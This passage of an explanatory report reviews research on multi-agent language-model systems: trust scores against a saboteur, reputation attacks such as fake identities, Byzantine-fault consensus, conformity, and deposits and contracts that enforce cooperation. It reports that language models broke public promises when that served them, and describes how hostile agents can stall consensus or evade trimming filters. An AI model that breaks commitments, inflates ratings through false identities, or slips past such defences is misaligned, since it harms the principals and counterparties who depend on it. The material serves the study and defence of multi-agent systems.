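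The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. "Own criteria" means that the language model decided how to judge the other parties.

| What the agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Beta scores only | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Beta scores and guidance | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
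| Own-criteria scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Own-criteria scores and guidance | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, guidance | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Random scores, guidance | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

The largest improvement compared with using no scores was 23 percentage points, for Grok with one hard bargainer. The honest parties' average gain over their minimums also rose by 43% to 45%, so they weren't merely accepting worse deals.

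The last two rows test whether the guidance would have worked without useful scores. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement fell by about five points in three of the four columns. With random scores, it changed by between −3 and +10 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But the 10-point rise was in the same column as the record gain of 23, so real scores beat random ones there by 13 points. That is probably a fairer estimate of how much knowing the saboteur helped.

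The researchers gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed, to separate the quality of the scores from how they were used. In the games with one hard bargainer, the guided agents' agreement rate was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than the unguided agents', depending on the scoring method. The largest gain, from 35.5% to 66.0%, came with beta scores.

Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust–agreement gap. They define it as the difference between the agreement rate a model actually reaches and the highest rate it could reach with its scores under any instructions for using them. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the 30.5 points are a minimum estimate. In the games with two hard bargainers, the rise was only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

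Part of the explanation is that if the saboteur votes no, a rule requiring four votes out of five requires all four honest parties to accept the deal. If a hard bargainer then turns down an acceptable offer, the deal fails. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened at least once in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that cast the deciding vote had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely (in 0.8% of cases) noted in its reasoning that this made its own vote decisive. Software could check before each vote whether an agent's vote would be decisive and show the agent the result, which might be more dependable than general advice about trust.

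Gemini was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur when it chose its own criteria, but benefited less from doing so. Its largest improvement was 16 points, in the games with one hard bargainer, and adding guidance to the scores made no significant difference. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of its deciding rejections, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. A principal can't assume that an agent will act on its assessment of the other parties, even when that assessment is accurate.

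The models were all small, fast versions, and the researchers prompted them to use trust instead of training them to. The saboteur also kept one identity for 20 games and could never be satisfied, which probably made it easier to detect than one that would settle for a bad deal. The saboteur's skill seems to matter. Agents that chose their own criteria and had guidance detected a Gemini saboteur 97% to 99% of the time, but a Grok saboteur only 89% to 96%. There was only ever one saboteur, too. Two that always voted no would make four votes out of five impossible, however much the honest parties knew about them. (The next section covers voting rules that can tolerate a given number of faulty participants.)

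### One liar, or one member who knows more

In August 2026, Anthropic reported two experiments in which an agent should treat a lone source in opposite ways. In the first, the agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about things it can't observe. Four scripted scouts each report part of the truth, and one lies at a fixed rate. The agent gets no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

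As the bad scout lied more often, Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62% accuracy in choosing routes. Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, stayed near 85%. For comparison, the researchers calculated the results of trusting every report and of excluding a scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every report and knowing exactly who was lying.

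In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the worse option. Each member also knew something the others didn't, and these facts together favored the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. (The 85% in the first experiment counts one agent's decisions, not a group's.) After discussion, groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36% of episodes, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed to share the facts or to believe them.

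More suspicion would help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. To see why, suppose an agent gives its own information a weight of 1 and everyone else's claims a weight of $w$.

- **A false report.** The grocer's agent knows that deliveries from the north site take 40 minutes. It has measured 30 minutes from the south site, but another agent falsely reports 80. Its estimate for the south is $(30 + 80w)/(1 + w)$, which stays below 40 only if $w$ is less than 1/4.
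- **Scattered facts.** Four agents all know two advantages of the north site, and each knows one different advantage of the south site. Each therefore starts out preferring the north by two to one. After they share what they know, an agent credits the south with $1 + 3w$ advantages, so it changes its mind only if $w$ is more than 1/3.

No single value of $w$ gives the right answer in both cases. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from its experiments and points out that people's trust depends on the source and the situation.

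A reputation score can give each source a different weight, but it should penalize a party for making claims that turn out to be false, not for merely standing alone. In the first experiment, the other scouts contradict the liar. In the second, nobody contradicts the member with the decisive fact, because the others know nothing about it. The TASMAN rubric risks penalizing parties for standing alone when it counts lone rejections against them. The instructions for the beta score are better in this respect, since they count a factual claim as good or bad only if the record confirms or contradicts it.

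Neither experiment fully resembles a negotiation. The four agents in the second one wanted the same outcome, while the toolmaker might have good reason to hide what it knows about the south site. Negotiators also make many claims that no one else can check, such as a firm's stated reservation value, so these would never enter such a record.

### Can a party reset or buy its reputation?

A party with two good and six bad observations has a beta score of 0.30. If it comes back under a new name, its score rises to 0.50. Jøsang and Ismail warned about this in 2002, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists other attacks. Members of a group can praise one another, competitors can post unfair complaints, and a party can build a good record to exploit later.

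Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The beta formula would not have stopped them. Twenty small honest sales give a score of 0.95, and one fraud lowers it only to 0.91. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each observation by the value of the sale. With that weighting, a fraud worth 100 times as much as each honest sale would lower the score to 0.17, but only after the buyer had paid.

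The best evidence that reputation can work among language-model agents comes from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed 20 agents, some selfish and some cooperative, in three situations where each could gain at the others' expense. In one, two agents each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, but a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. The other two situations involved joining an energy-saving programme and keeping promises to investors.

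After each encounter, an agent described its partner's behaviour in words, scored it between −1 and 1, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. Agents could also gossip about others. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

| System | Cooperate or defect | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
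| Reputation only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip only | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Two other models gave similar results in the first situation, with a rate of 0.95 for the full system and 0.10 and 0.25 without it.

These results address part of the objection. Agents that relied only on their own experience cooperated almost as much as those that also heard gossip, so a small group that meets often could ignore second-hand reports without losing much cooperation. That would make mutual praise and unfair complaints much less useful. Gossip was also a poor source of warnings, because about 90% of it in the energy-saving situation was positive. Ren and colleagues had listeners judge the credibility of gossip from the speaker's reputation and from how much of the earlier gossip had seemed unreliable.

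The experiment leaves other questions open for two reasons. The same 20 named agents took part throughout each run, so none could escape a bad record by changing its name. The selfish agents were told to maximise their own gains, but they weren't told to earn trust and then exploit it.

Learning whom to trust is very hard in an open market. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where anyone can list an agent and rate others. By May 2026, less than four months after launch, the registries on three blockchains (shared public ledgers) held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. Posting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

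An owner can't rate its own agent directly, but it can open another account and rate the agent from there. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses three false identities to praise a fourth. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated false identities. When they removed the flagged ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid rating left, as did 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. Reviewers can attach proof of payment but don't have to. Requiring proof would make fake ratings more expensive, though accomplices could still pay one another.

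Distrusting newcomers stops agents from escaping a bad record by taking a new name, but it also penalises honest newcomers. Sarker and colleagues found that starting every trust score at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised detection of the saboteur by 14 points, with no clear effect on agreement. But all five parties started with the same score, so the test doesn't measure what an honest party would lose by joining an established group with a score of 0.1.

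*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends linking each identity to a unique real-world identifier. This is easy for the three firms, which have to sign the lease as registered companies, so resets should be a much smaller problem for them than for strangers in an open market.

Even a registered company can change its agent. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with replaced code. Suppose the toolmaker has 18 good observations and one bad, for a score of 0.90, and then switches to a different model. Its principal is the same, but much of the record describes an agent that no longer negotiates. The other firms could require notice of the change and keep only a tenth of the old counts, which would lower the score to 0.72. Two bad dealings would then lower it to 0.47,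 compared with 0.83 if the firms had kept the full record.

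## Reaching one decision when some agents are faulty

A reputation score helps an agent judge the others, but it doesn't ensure that all the agents reach the same decision. Suppose the three firms have settled on the south site. If the grocer's software records a March opening and the toolmaker's software records a September one, the firms will act on different contracts even though the bargaining is over.

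Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Unlike parties in a bargain, who care which outcome they get, the agents may find several outcomes acceptable and only need to end up with the same one. A good method has both safety, which means that honest agents never settle on a wrong value or on conflicting ones, and liveness, which means that they eventually reach a decision. Neither is enough alone, since agents could achieve safety by never deciding, or liveness by each deciding at once without consulting the others.

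Reaching one decision is difficult because of Byzantine faults. A participant with such a fault may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different participants. The cause could be a bug, a break-in or a hostile principal.

A firm that votes against a bad deal isn't faulty, so nobody should override its refusal with a method meant for faulty agents. Once the parties have voted under their decision rule, consensus ensures that everyone records the same result, which may be "no deal".

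### Four agents and one liar

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states two classical results. No method can guarantee agreement among $N$ agents, $B$ of them Byzantine, unless $N \geq 3B + 1$. Exact agreement also takes at least $B + 1$ rounds of messages. Both results assume that every agent can message every other, that messages arrive on time, and that recipients know who sent them.

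To see why three agents can't tolerate one fault, suppose the landlord's agent announces the opening date to the grocer's and the brewer's. The two firms' agents then tell each other what they heard. Honest agents must record the same date, and if the landlord's agent is honest, it must be the date that agent sent. The grocer's agent hears "March" from the landlord's, while the brewer's says it heard "September". There are two possible explanations:

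- The landlord's agent is faulty and told the two firms different dates.
- The brewer's agent is faulty and is lying about what it heard.

The grocer's agent sees the same messages whether the brewer's agent or the landlord's agent is faulty. If the brewer's agent is faulty, the right answer is March, so the grocer's agent must choose March in both cases. By the same reasoning, a brewer's agent that heard "September" from the landlord's agent must choose September. So when the landlord's agent is faulty and tells the other two different dates, the two honest agents record different dates.

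Adding the toolmaker solves the problem. The landlord's agent sends a date to all three firms. Each firm's agent forwards the date it received to the other two, then records the date that appears most often among its three reports.

| Faulty agent | Grocer's reports | Brewer's reports | Toolmaker's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's (says it heard September) | March, March, September | March, March, September | – |
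| Landlord's (tells only the toolmaker September) | March, March, September | March, March, September | March, March, September |

All the honest agents record March in both cases. If the landlord's agent is faulty, the other three are honest and share everything they heard, so they all hold the same three reports no matter what the landlord's agent sent.

The same argument applies to larger groups. If $N$ is $3B$ or less, the agents can be divided into three camps of at most $B$ each, and the camps are in the same position as the three agents above. Tolerating two faults therefore takes at least seven agents, and tolerating three takes at least ten.

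In the first round, a faulty landlord's agent can tell the grocer March and the toolmaker September, and neither can notice until they compare reports in the second. With two faulty agents, one could lie in the second round as well, so the others need a third round to compare those reports. If up to $B$ agents are faulty, a report that has passed through $B + 1$ different agents must have passed through an honest one. The number of messages grows quickly. In the method that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, four agents exchange nine messages and seven agents exchange 156.

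With digital signatures, the brewer's agent can expose the landlord's agent by showing the grocer's agent the signed message containing "September". Three agents are then enough if messages arrive on time. But *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) points out that the $3B + 1$ limit applies when delays are unpredictable, and the paper's own system needs $3B + 1$ agents even with signatures.

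### Language models that never finish

These results show what a well-designed algorithm can achieve. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement by talking. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a reason for it, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and at least one honest agent had started with it.

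The researchers ran 600 games without any faulty agents, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3 in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Half the prompts warned that hostile agents might be present.

| Games without faulty agents | Success |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller model) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (larger model) | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the warning | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
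| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Most failures were of liveness, meaning the agents ran out of time before agreeing. They rarely stopped on conflicting or invalid numbers. Everyone sees the same list, so the agents would succeed in one round, every time, if each adopted the smallest number on it. They had no such rule. They were prompted to look at what most others were proposing, which gives little guidance when all the numbers are different.

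Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games with each number of hostile agents. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced success, again mostly through timeouts. The groups of 9, 10 and 11 were within the classical limit, but the group of 12, with four hostile agents, was one agent too small. The hostile agents also couldn't send different messages to different agents, which is the tactic that makes the limit necessary.

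The stopping rule probably made matters worse. Six of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop when there was one hostile agent, but all eight had to vote to stop when three or four hostile agents kept voting to continue. A single hesitant honest agent could then prolong the game. One part of the warning prompt also said that all agents had to propose the same number, which a hostile agent can easily prevent. The results therefore reflect the prompts and the voting rule as well as the models.

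A timeout does less damage than a false agreement when the parties can accept having no deal. But a timeout is a serious failure when they need an answer by a certain time, such as which supplier will deliver tomorrow.

### Removing the extremes

Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from Meta. The agents did not vote on when to stop, and any common number counted as success. The hostile agents had instructions to split the honest ones by pushing numbers up or down. With 15 honest agents, the classical limit allows seven hostile ones, but the group often failed with only two.

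The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus algorithms. Before an agent sees the proposals, ordinary code sorts them and removes the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest. Suppose seven agents, two of them faulty, propose 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 48 and 49. With $B = 2$, the filter leaves 22, 24 and 26. Every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals, because at most $B$ agents are faulty and any number they propose outside that range must be among the $B$ lowest or the $B$ highest.

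The table shows how often the honest agents agreed at three levels of randomness (temperature), based on ten runs per figure.

| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two | Two, with filter | Four | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The individual percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but the filter's advantage is clear. Giving the unfiltered agents more rounds didn't reliably help. When six agents were hostile, the unfiltered groups failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

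The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of hostile agents. When the filter removed six numbers from each end, the group agreed in all ten runs with zero, two or four hostile agents. With none, the filter raised success from 60% to 100%, probably partly because it left only about three of 15 numbers, which made the choice simpler.

The test favored the filter because the hostile agents pushed toward extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and didn't know it was there. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The classical algorithm's guarantee also depends on a fixed formula for calculating the next number from those that remain. In this test, a language model chose the next number, so the guarantee doesn't apply, though the near-perfect results are encouraging.

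Sorting doesn't work for answers that have no highest or lowest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which each agent scores the other agents' answers for correctness, discards a fixed number of those that scored below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The paper compares this with a method that trusts each agent's stated confidence. Seven agents answered 30 common-sense questions, and one hostile agent always claimed to be 100% confident. When every agent could message every other, the accuracy of the strongest agents (running on GPT-5) fell from 85% to 17% with the confidence method and from 83% to 82% with the scoring method. An agent should not let other agents decide how much weight their own claims get. But scoring requires questions whose answers an agent can check, which rules out questions such as what a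 fair rent is.

### Different words, same meaning

Consensus algorithms compare values exactly, but language models can express the same decision in many ways. "Rent is due on the first" and "tenants pay monthly in advance" may or may not describe the same obligation. Xu and Ounis tried to certify agreement on meaning. Their agents judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and gave reasons. The protocol works as follows, where $f$ is the number of faulty agents it should tolerate:

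1. It groups the answers by verdict and takes the largest group. If fewer than $2f + 1$ agents are in it, there is no decision.
2. A program turns each agent's answer, including its reasons, into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Similar answers should point in similar directions.
3. If at least $2f + 1$ answers in the group lie within 0.65 radians (37 degrees) of a central one, the protocol certifies the verdict and a summary of the shared meaning.
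4. Otherwise, it certifies only the verdict, or makes no decision if the verdict has no clear lead.

A certificate carries $2f + 1$ signatures, so at least $f + 1$ honest agents have signed it.

Xu and Ounis found no safety benefit from the extra check on meaning. They prove that, at the same level of guarantee, the check can't certify any decision that a signed majority vote would miss. In their tests, the two methods certified exactly the same tasks. They have withdrawn the claims they made for the check in an earlier version of the paper.

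The check also often missed bad reasoning. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that a tenth of their answers were at least 0.99 radians from the centre, well outside the limit. Many of the attacks that kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasons were closer to the centre than that. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, the check caught at most 8% of these attacks. A simpler comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%.

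A stricter answer format made honest agents' answers about 20 times more alike, which made attacks stand out. This suggests recording the warehouse deal as a site, a month and three rents. Code can compare those fields exactly, so nobody has to decide whether two paragraphs mean the same thing.

Xu and Ounis also found that, in their own protocol, two faulty agents could reverse the honest majority's decision. Eight honest agents had split five to three in favor of "insufficient". The two faulty agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favored "support". The protocol then certified the honest minority's view with five valid signatures.

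Their fix requires a lead of at least one vote, which still doesn't guarantee that the winner had the most honest votes. If the honest agents had split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", the two faulty votes would have put "support" ahead five to four. A lead of more than $f$ votes (here, at least three) does guarantee this, but more rounds would end without a decision.

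### Seven copies of one model

The $3B + 1$ limit says how many faults a group can survive, but not how likely it is to stay within that number. Seven agents can tolerate two faults. If each has a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the probability of three or more faults is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{7-k} \approx 0.4\%.$$

If all seven are copies of one model that fail together, the probability is 5%, about 13 times as high, and the group is no more reliable than a single agent. Adding more copies that fail together would leave the probability at 5%, whereas thirteen independent agents can tolerate four faults and would exceed that limit only about 0.03% of the time.

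Using a second model can even make the group less reliable. The table assumes that each model fails 5% of the time, that copies of the same model always fail together, and that different models fail independently.

| Models used by the seven agents | Copies of each | Chance of more than two faults |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 5.0% |
| Two | 4, 3 | 9.8% |
| Three | 3, 2, 2 | 5.2% |
| Four | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.4% |
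| Seven | 1 each | 0.4% |

When the agents are split between two models, the failure of either model is enough to exceed the limit. The risk falls below 5% only when no more than two agents run on the same model. In general, a group meant to tolerate $B$ faults should have no more than $B$ agents running on any one model.

Real copies don't always fail together, since they see different messages and their answers are partly random. But even a small shared cause matters. If one percentage point of each agent's 5% comes from a cause that affects all seven at once, the group's risk rises from 0.4% to about 1.2%. Different models could also share a cause, for example if they all read the same misleading document. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often agents fail on the same cases. Their individual error rates aren't enough. (Identical agents can also swamp a shared resource by all choosing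 it at once, a problem for the next section.)

Copies can also develop a shared error by interacting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents repeatedly chose a word and received a reward if they matched. According to a summary by NERDS (2026), Aiello's research group in Copenhagen, some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavored. Others developed a strong preference although each member had started neutral. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Testing one copy or a small group may therefore not reveal what a large group will choose.

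### Following the majority

Agents can also reach consensus by copying the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method. Half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The software picks one agent at random, shows it the others' current choices, and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory and are not told to agree.

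Let $m$ be the share of agents choosing "k" minus the share choosing "z". The researchers found that for almost every model, the probability of choosing "k" was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The "majority force" $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group currently chooses "k", so $m = 0.2$. An agent with $\beta = 0.5$ chooses "k" 55% of the time, which moves the group back toward an even split. At $\beta = 1$ it chooses "k" 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split, and at $\beta = 2$ it does so 69% of the time, so the majority grows.

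Larger groups need a stronger force β to reach complete agreement. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. At $\beta = 2$ this is 1.8%, or about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. In a group of $N$ agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one only when $\beta$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

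For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. Together, the two effects give each model a critical group size, above which full agreement would take impractically long. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a strong enough majority force at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models date from 2024, so current ones may have quite different limits.

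Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tests, and they attribute the decline to the social setting in the prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. In its tests, agents recognized a 75% to 25% majority at every group size but had more trouble with narrow majorities in longer lists. If perception is the cause, showing agents the totals instead of a long list of names could raise the limit considerably.

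Either way, these experiments can't show whether groups make good decisions, because neither option was better than the other. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

A later study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions on which the models did have preferences. It replaced $m$ in the formula with $m + h$, where $h$ represents an agent's own leaning. When conformity is strong and the leaning is weak, a group can stay for a long time in a position it would not have reached from an even start.

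When 50 agents running on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between two positions on gender classification, they moved to the same position in every run. When 90% of them started on the other side, nearly every run ended there instead. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group chose renewable energy from every starting point. A large starting majority could trap the group on the side it wouldn't choose from an even split in more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

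The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds, then later removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved the group of 50, and it stayed in its new position after they left. On energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. The gender result shows that removing hostile agents may not undo the damage, so the group may have to vote again from independent first answers. It doesn't show that a handful of agents can take over, because 35 out of 85 is more than the third that Byzantine algorithms can tolerate.

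Conformity makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence than it appears. If seven agents all choose the south site after answering separately, the vote reflects seven judgements, but it may reflect only one if six of them saw the first agent's answer. The groups with scattered information in the previous section also tended to agree on the wrong option. Agents should therefore submit their assessments before seeing anyone else's, even if they discuss them afterwards.

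### What to leave to ordinary code

The consensus experiments used small models, and more capable ones may agree much more reliably. That isn't a good reason to let them decide by conversation when a few lines of code can count votes correctly every time. A fixed algorithm should take the decision when three conditions hold:

- The agents can express their answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a list.
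- They have already settled what they want, or have agreed on a rule for combining their preferences.
- A missing or conflicting record would do real harm, as with payments, contracts and delivery dates.

The language model is still useful for suggesting deals, explaining a clause and estimating what a site is worth to the firm it represents. A consensus algorithm can't do the rest of the bargaining. Removing the highest and lowest rent proposals would get the agents to agree on a number, but perhaps one that no firm would accept.

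For the warehouse, each agent could compare the final draft with its principal's limits and sign a yes or no on the exact site, month and rents. Code would record a deal only if all three signed yes to the same terms, and "no deal" otherwise. A deadline would prevent the endless discussions that Berdoz and colleagues observed.

Just before the deadline, the toolmaker's agent, if faulty, could send its signed yes only to the grocer's agent, so that the grocer records a deal and the brewer doesn't. To prevent this, the agents need a second round in which they only forward signatures from the first, and the code must ignore any new vote that arrives in that round. If at most one agent is faulty and messages arrive on time, the two honest agents will then hold the same votes.

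None of this checks whether the votes are correct. If all three agents run on the same model and misread the lease in the same way, the code will record three valid signatures on a bad lease. A different model or a lawyer should read the lease before the agents sign.

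## Conflict and congestion without a binding agreement

A signed record of what the parties decided doesn't make anyone carry it out. Many parties that share a road, a computer system or an energy reserve depend on one another without signing anything. Each may see an outcome that would be better for everyone and still have good reason not to do its part.

### Why each firm holds back

Suppose a baker and a printer move in next to the warehouse, and all five firms use the same bad access road. Each firm can pay 10 (in thousands of euros) into a repair fund or pay nothing. Every euro spent on the road saves two euros in delivery costs, and the five firms share the savings equally whether or not they paid. A payment of 10 therefore creates savings of 20, but only 4 of that goes to the payer. Holding back leaves a firm 6 better off, whatever the others do:

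| Other firms that pay | Firm nets if it pays | Firm nets if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

If all five pay, each gains 10. If each does what is best for itself, nobody pays and nobody gains.

The temptation to hold back grows with the number of firms. With $n$ firms, a firm that pays 10 gets back $20/n$ from its own payment, so holding back saves it $10 - 20/n$. The saving is 0 with two firms, 3.3 with three, 6 with five and 9 with 20, although each firm still gains 10 if everyone pays.

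Promising to pay doesn't change these numbers. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily broke public promises when doing so served their interests. The researchers wrote the promises for the models, so the test doesn't show how often a model would break a promise it had chosen to make.

### Deposits, contracts, mediators and readable programs

A forfeitable deposit does change the payoffs. Each firm gives a third party a sum that it loses if it fails to pay its share of the repairs. Because not paying saves a firm 6, any deposit above 6 makes paying the better choice, whatever the others do. If all five firms split the forfeited money, the offender gets a fifth of its own deposit back, so the deposit must exceed 7.5. A firm can avoid the penalty by never making a deposit, so the scheme should start only once all five firms have deposited.

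An all-or-nothing contract includes this condition. Each firm signs a binding promise to pay that takes effect only if all five sign. A firm that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and gains 10 if the rest agree. But one refusal stops the repairs, and the last firm to sign can demand money for its signature. Requiring only three signatures would bring back the original problem, because the three payers would net 2 each while the other two firms would net 12 each.

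A mediator is a program that makes the payments itself. Each firm decides whether to delegate its choice to the mediator, whose plan everyone can read. The mediator might pay for all five firms if all five delegate, and for none otherwise. Unlike the contract, it can also have a plan for when only some firms delegate.

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed another approach in 2004, in which the parties submit programs that read one another before acting. Each firm could submit a program that pays only if the other four are exact copies of it. No firm gains by submitting anything else, because the others would then pay nothing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes can fail when parties can't fully inspect the code or can change it after inspection. Both problems are serious for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program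 and on instructions that a principal may want to keep private.

| Device | What it needs | What gets harder with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Someone to hold the money and check who paid | The deposit must be larger (above 6 with five firms, above 9 with 20) |
| All-or-nothing contract | Enforcement and every signature | If each firm independently signs 95% of the time, all sign 77% of the time with five firms and 36% with 20 |
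| Mediator | Control over payments and a plan everyone trusts | A plan for every possible group of delegating firms covers 32 cases with five firms and about a million with 20 |
| Programs that read one another | Complete code that can't change later | Five programs need 20 readings and 20 need 380, and one altered copy makes all the others hold back |

### Do language models use these devices?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such devices. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games, including a three-player version of the road fund. In the contract and mediator versions, the agents first proposed their own contracts or mediators and voted on which to use. A contract set payments between players based on how each one acted.

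The table shows average scores, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone acts selfishly and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best.

| Rules | All six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past actions | 0.32 | – |
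| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing the rules made the largest difference here, taking the same models from 0.07 to 0.80. Choosing better models helped only when the rules rewarded cooperation. Without a device, switching to the models that earned the most points made the group slightly worse off.

Three of the four games have only two players, so the averages may overstate what larger groups would achieve. In the three-player game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed made cooperating at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. Mediators were harder to design for three players, and those the agents proposed worked about 22% less often than in the simplest two-player games. In repeated play, punishment is also harder to target in larger groups. If one of the five firms doesn't pay for the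 road, the others can punish it by withholding their own payments next year, but that also hurts the firms that did pay.

The low score for reputation seems to conflict with the experiment by Ren and colleagues described earlier, in which reputation raised cooperation above 80%. One likely reason is that Ren's agents could refuse to deal again with a partner who had a bad reputation, while Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random. Some of Ren's agents also started out cooperative.

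The contracts in *CoopEval* also covered actions that a program could check. Terms in real agreements are often vaguer. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two players negotiate in ordinary language and a language model turns the result into a structured contract, which software enforces at the end of the game. This makes plain-language agreements enforceable, but if the model misreads a term, the software will enforce something the players didn't agree to.

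### When staying is safe only if others stay

Sometimes a party would gladly do its part if it knew the others would do theirs. A bank depositor earns more by leaving money in the bank than by withdrawing it, as long as the bank survives. But if many depositors withdraw, the bank must sell assets cheaply to pay them, and those who stayed may lose their money.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated this with 15 depositors. They also tested a borrower whose eight creditors could demand repayment early, and a crowdfunded project that needed 14 of 15 possible pledges. Each of seven models played every version five times, with copies of that model in all the roles. When agents had no way to commit, they could see the overall financial position but couldn't talk to one another or see who had done what.

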